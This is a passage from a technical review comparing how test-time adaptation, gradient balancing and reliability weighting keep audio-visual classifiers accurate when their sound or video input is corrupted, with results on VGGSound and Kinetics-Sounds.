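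TENT fails most where the model starts out least accurate. On VGGSound, it lowers accuracy from 20.39% to 1.04% under Gaussian noise, but only from 48.46% to 47.53% under spatter. Without resets, accuracy soon settles at 0.33% on VGGSound and about 3.1% on Kinetics-Sounds. A model that gave every clip the same label would score roughly the same, since the datasets have 309 and 32 labels respectively. Such a model can have an entropy close to zero, and entropy is what TENT minimizes.

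SuMi's result on VGGSound is almost identical to the unadapted model's. Maharana and colleagues used a step size ten times smaller there than on Kinetics-Sounds, so SuMi may have changed the model very little. SuMi is also a poor example of a remedy without consistency, because its mutual-information loss links the modalities. Since CAV-MAE had contrastive pre-training, the other adaptation methods show only that a model can gain robustness without a further consistency term. They do not show whether it could do so without ever having had one.

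### READ's drift towards video

READ can change how much the model relies on each modality after training. With Gaussian noise in both streams of VGGSound, Maharana and colleagues measured how strongly audio positions attended to video positions in one block of the joint encoder. On their scale, this attention rose from 13.09 to 20.04 over 100 updates. They consider this a growing modality bias because sound carries more of the useful information in VGGSound.

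The process can reinforce its own bias. If the video happens to produce more confident predictions for one batch, the update increases attention to the video, so the model relies on it more in the next batch, whether or not those predictions are correct. A consistency term in the original training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the bias comes from later updates.

Maharana and colleagues blame the drift for READ's weaker results under joint corruption, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They measured the drift under Gaussian noise, where READ raised accuracy from 20.39% to 38.30%. AV2C shifted attention towards the sound in that condition and scored almost the same, 38.34%. READ lost accuracy under other corruptions, including the underwater condition, where accuracy fell from 42.19% to 25.67%, but they report no attention measurements for that condition.

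READ also gained more from joint corruption than from corruption of a single stream:

| Corrupted stream | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | −0.86 | +1.56 |
| Sound only | +2.81 | +1.28 |
| Both | +3.20 | +4.15 |

READ's larger gains under joint corruption don't fit the explanation that it works by turning to the cleaner stream and fails when there isn't one. However, joint corruption leaves more accuracy to recover, so these gains don't prove that READ handles it better. When only the video was corrupted on VGGSound, every adaptation method in this comparison did slightly worse than the unadapted model.

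The stronger evidence against READ comes from running it for a long time without resets. On Kinetics-Sounds, its accuracy under the last corruption was 24.66%, compared with 79.44% for the unadapted model. Attention drift may contribute, but errors that build up over successive updates would have the same effect.

### Requirements and weak points

The gains from these remedies aren't comparable, because the experiments measured emotion recognition, speech transcription and event recognition under different conditions. Their requirements are easier to compare:

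| | Gradient balancing | Reliability weighting | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | For training | For training | None beyond the original training |
| Corrupted data | None | Noisy sound in training, for AD-AVSR | The unlabelled clips met in use |
| Extra computation | 1.6% more training time for probes, 7.3% with OGM-GE; PDMP first trains a model on each modality | 2.3% more operations and 22% more weights, for AD-AVSR | An update for every batch in use |
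| Tested on corrupted inputs | No | Yes, mainly corrupted sound | Yes, both streams |
| Main weakness | Can suppress a useful modality | Scores depend on the damaged inputs | Can reinforce wrong predictions |

Gradient balancing takes the least computation to run, since it adds nothing after training, but it has the least evidence as a remedy for corruption. Test-time adaptation has the best evidence under joint corruption but is the riskiest to use, because a video call could switch from traffic noise to a covered camera at any moment and the system would have no signal to reset.

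None of these experiments involved active speaker detection, and only the synthetic test of OGM-GE included a known shortcut. Selecting clips on which the model is confident could strengthen a shortcut. A detector that relies on the hiss of an actor's microphone would be most confident on clips with that hiss, so EATA or AV2C would learn most from those clips.
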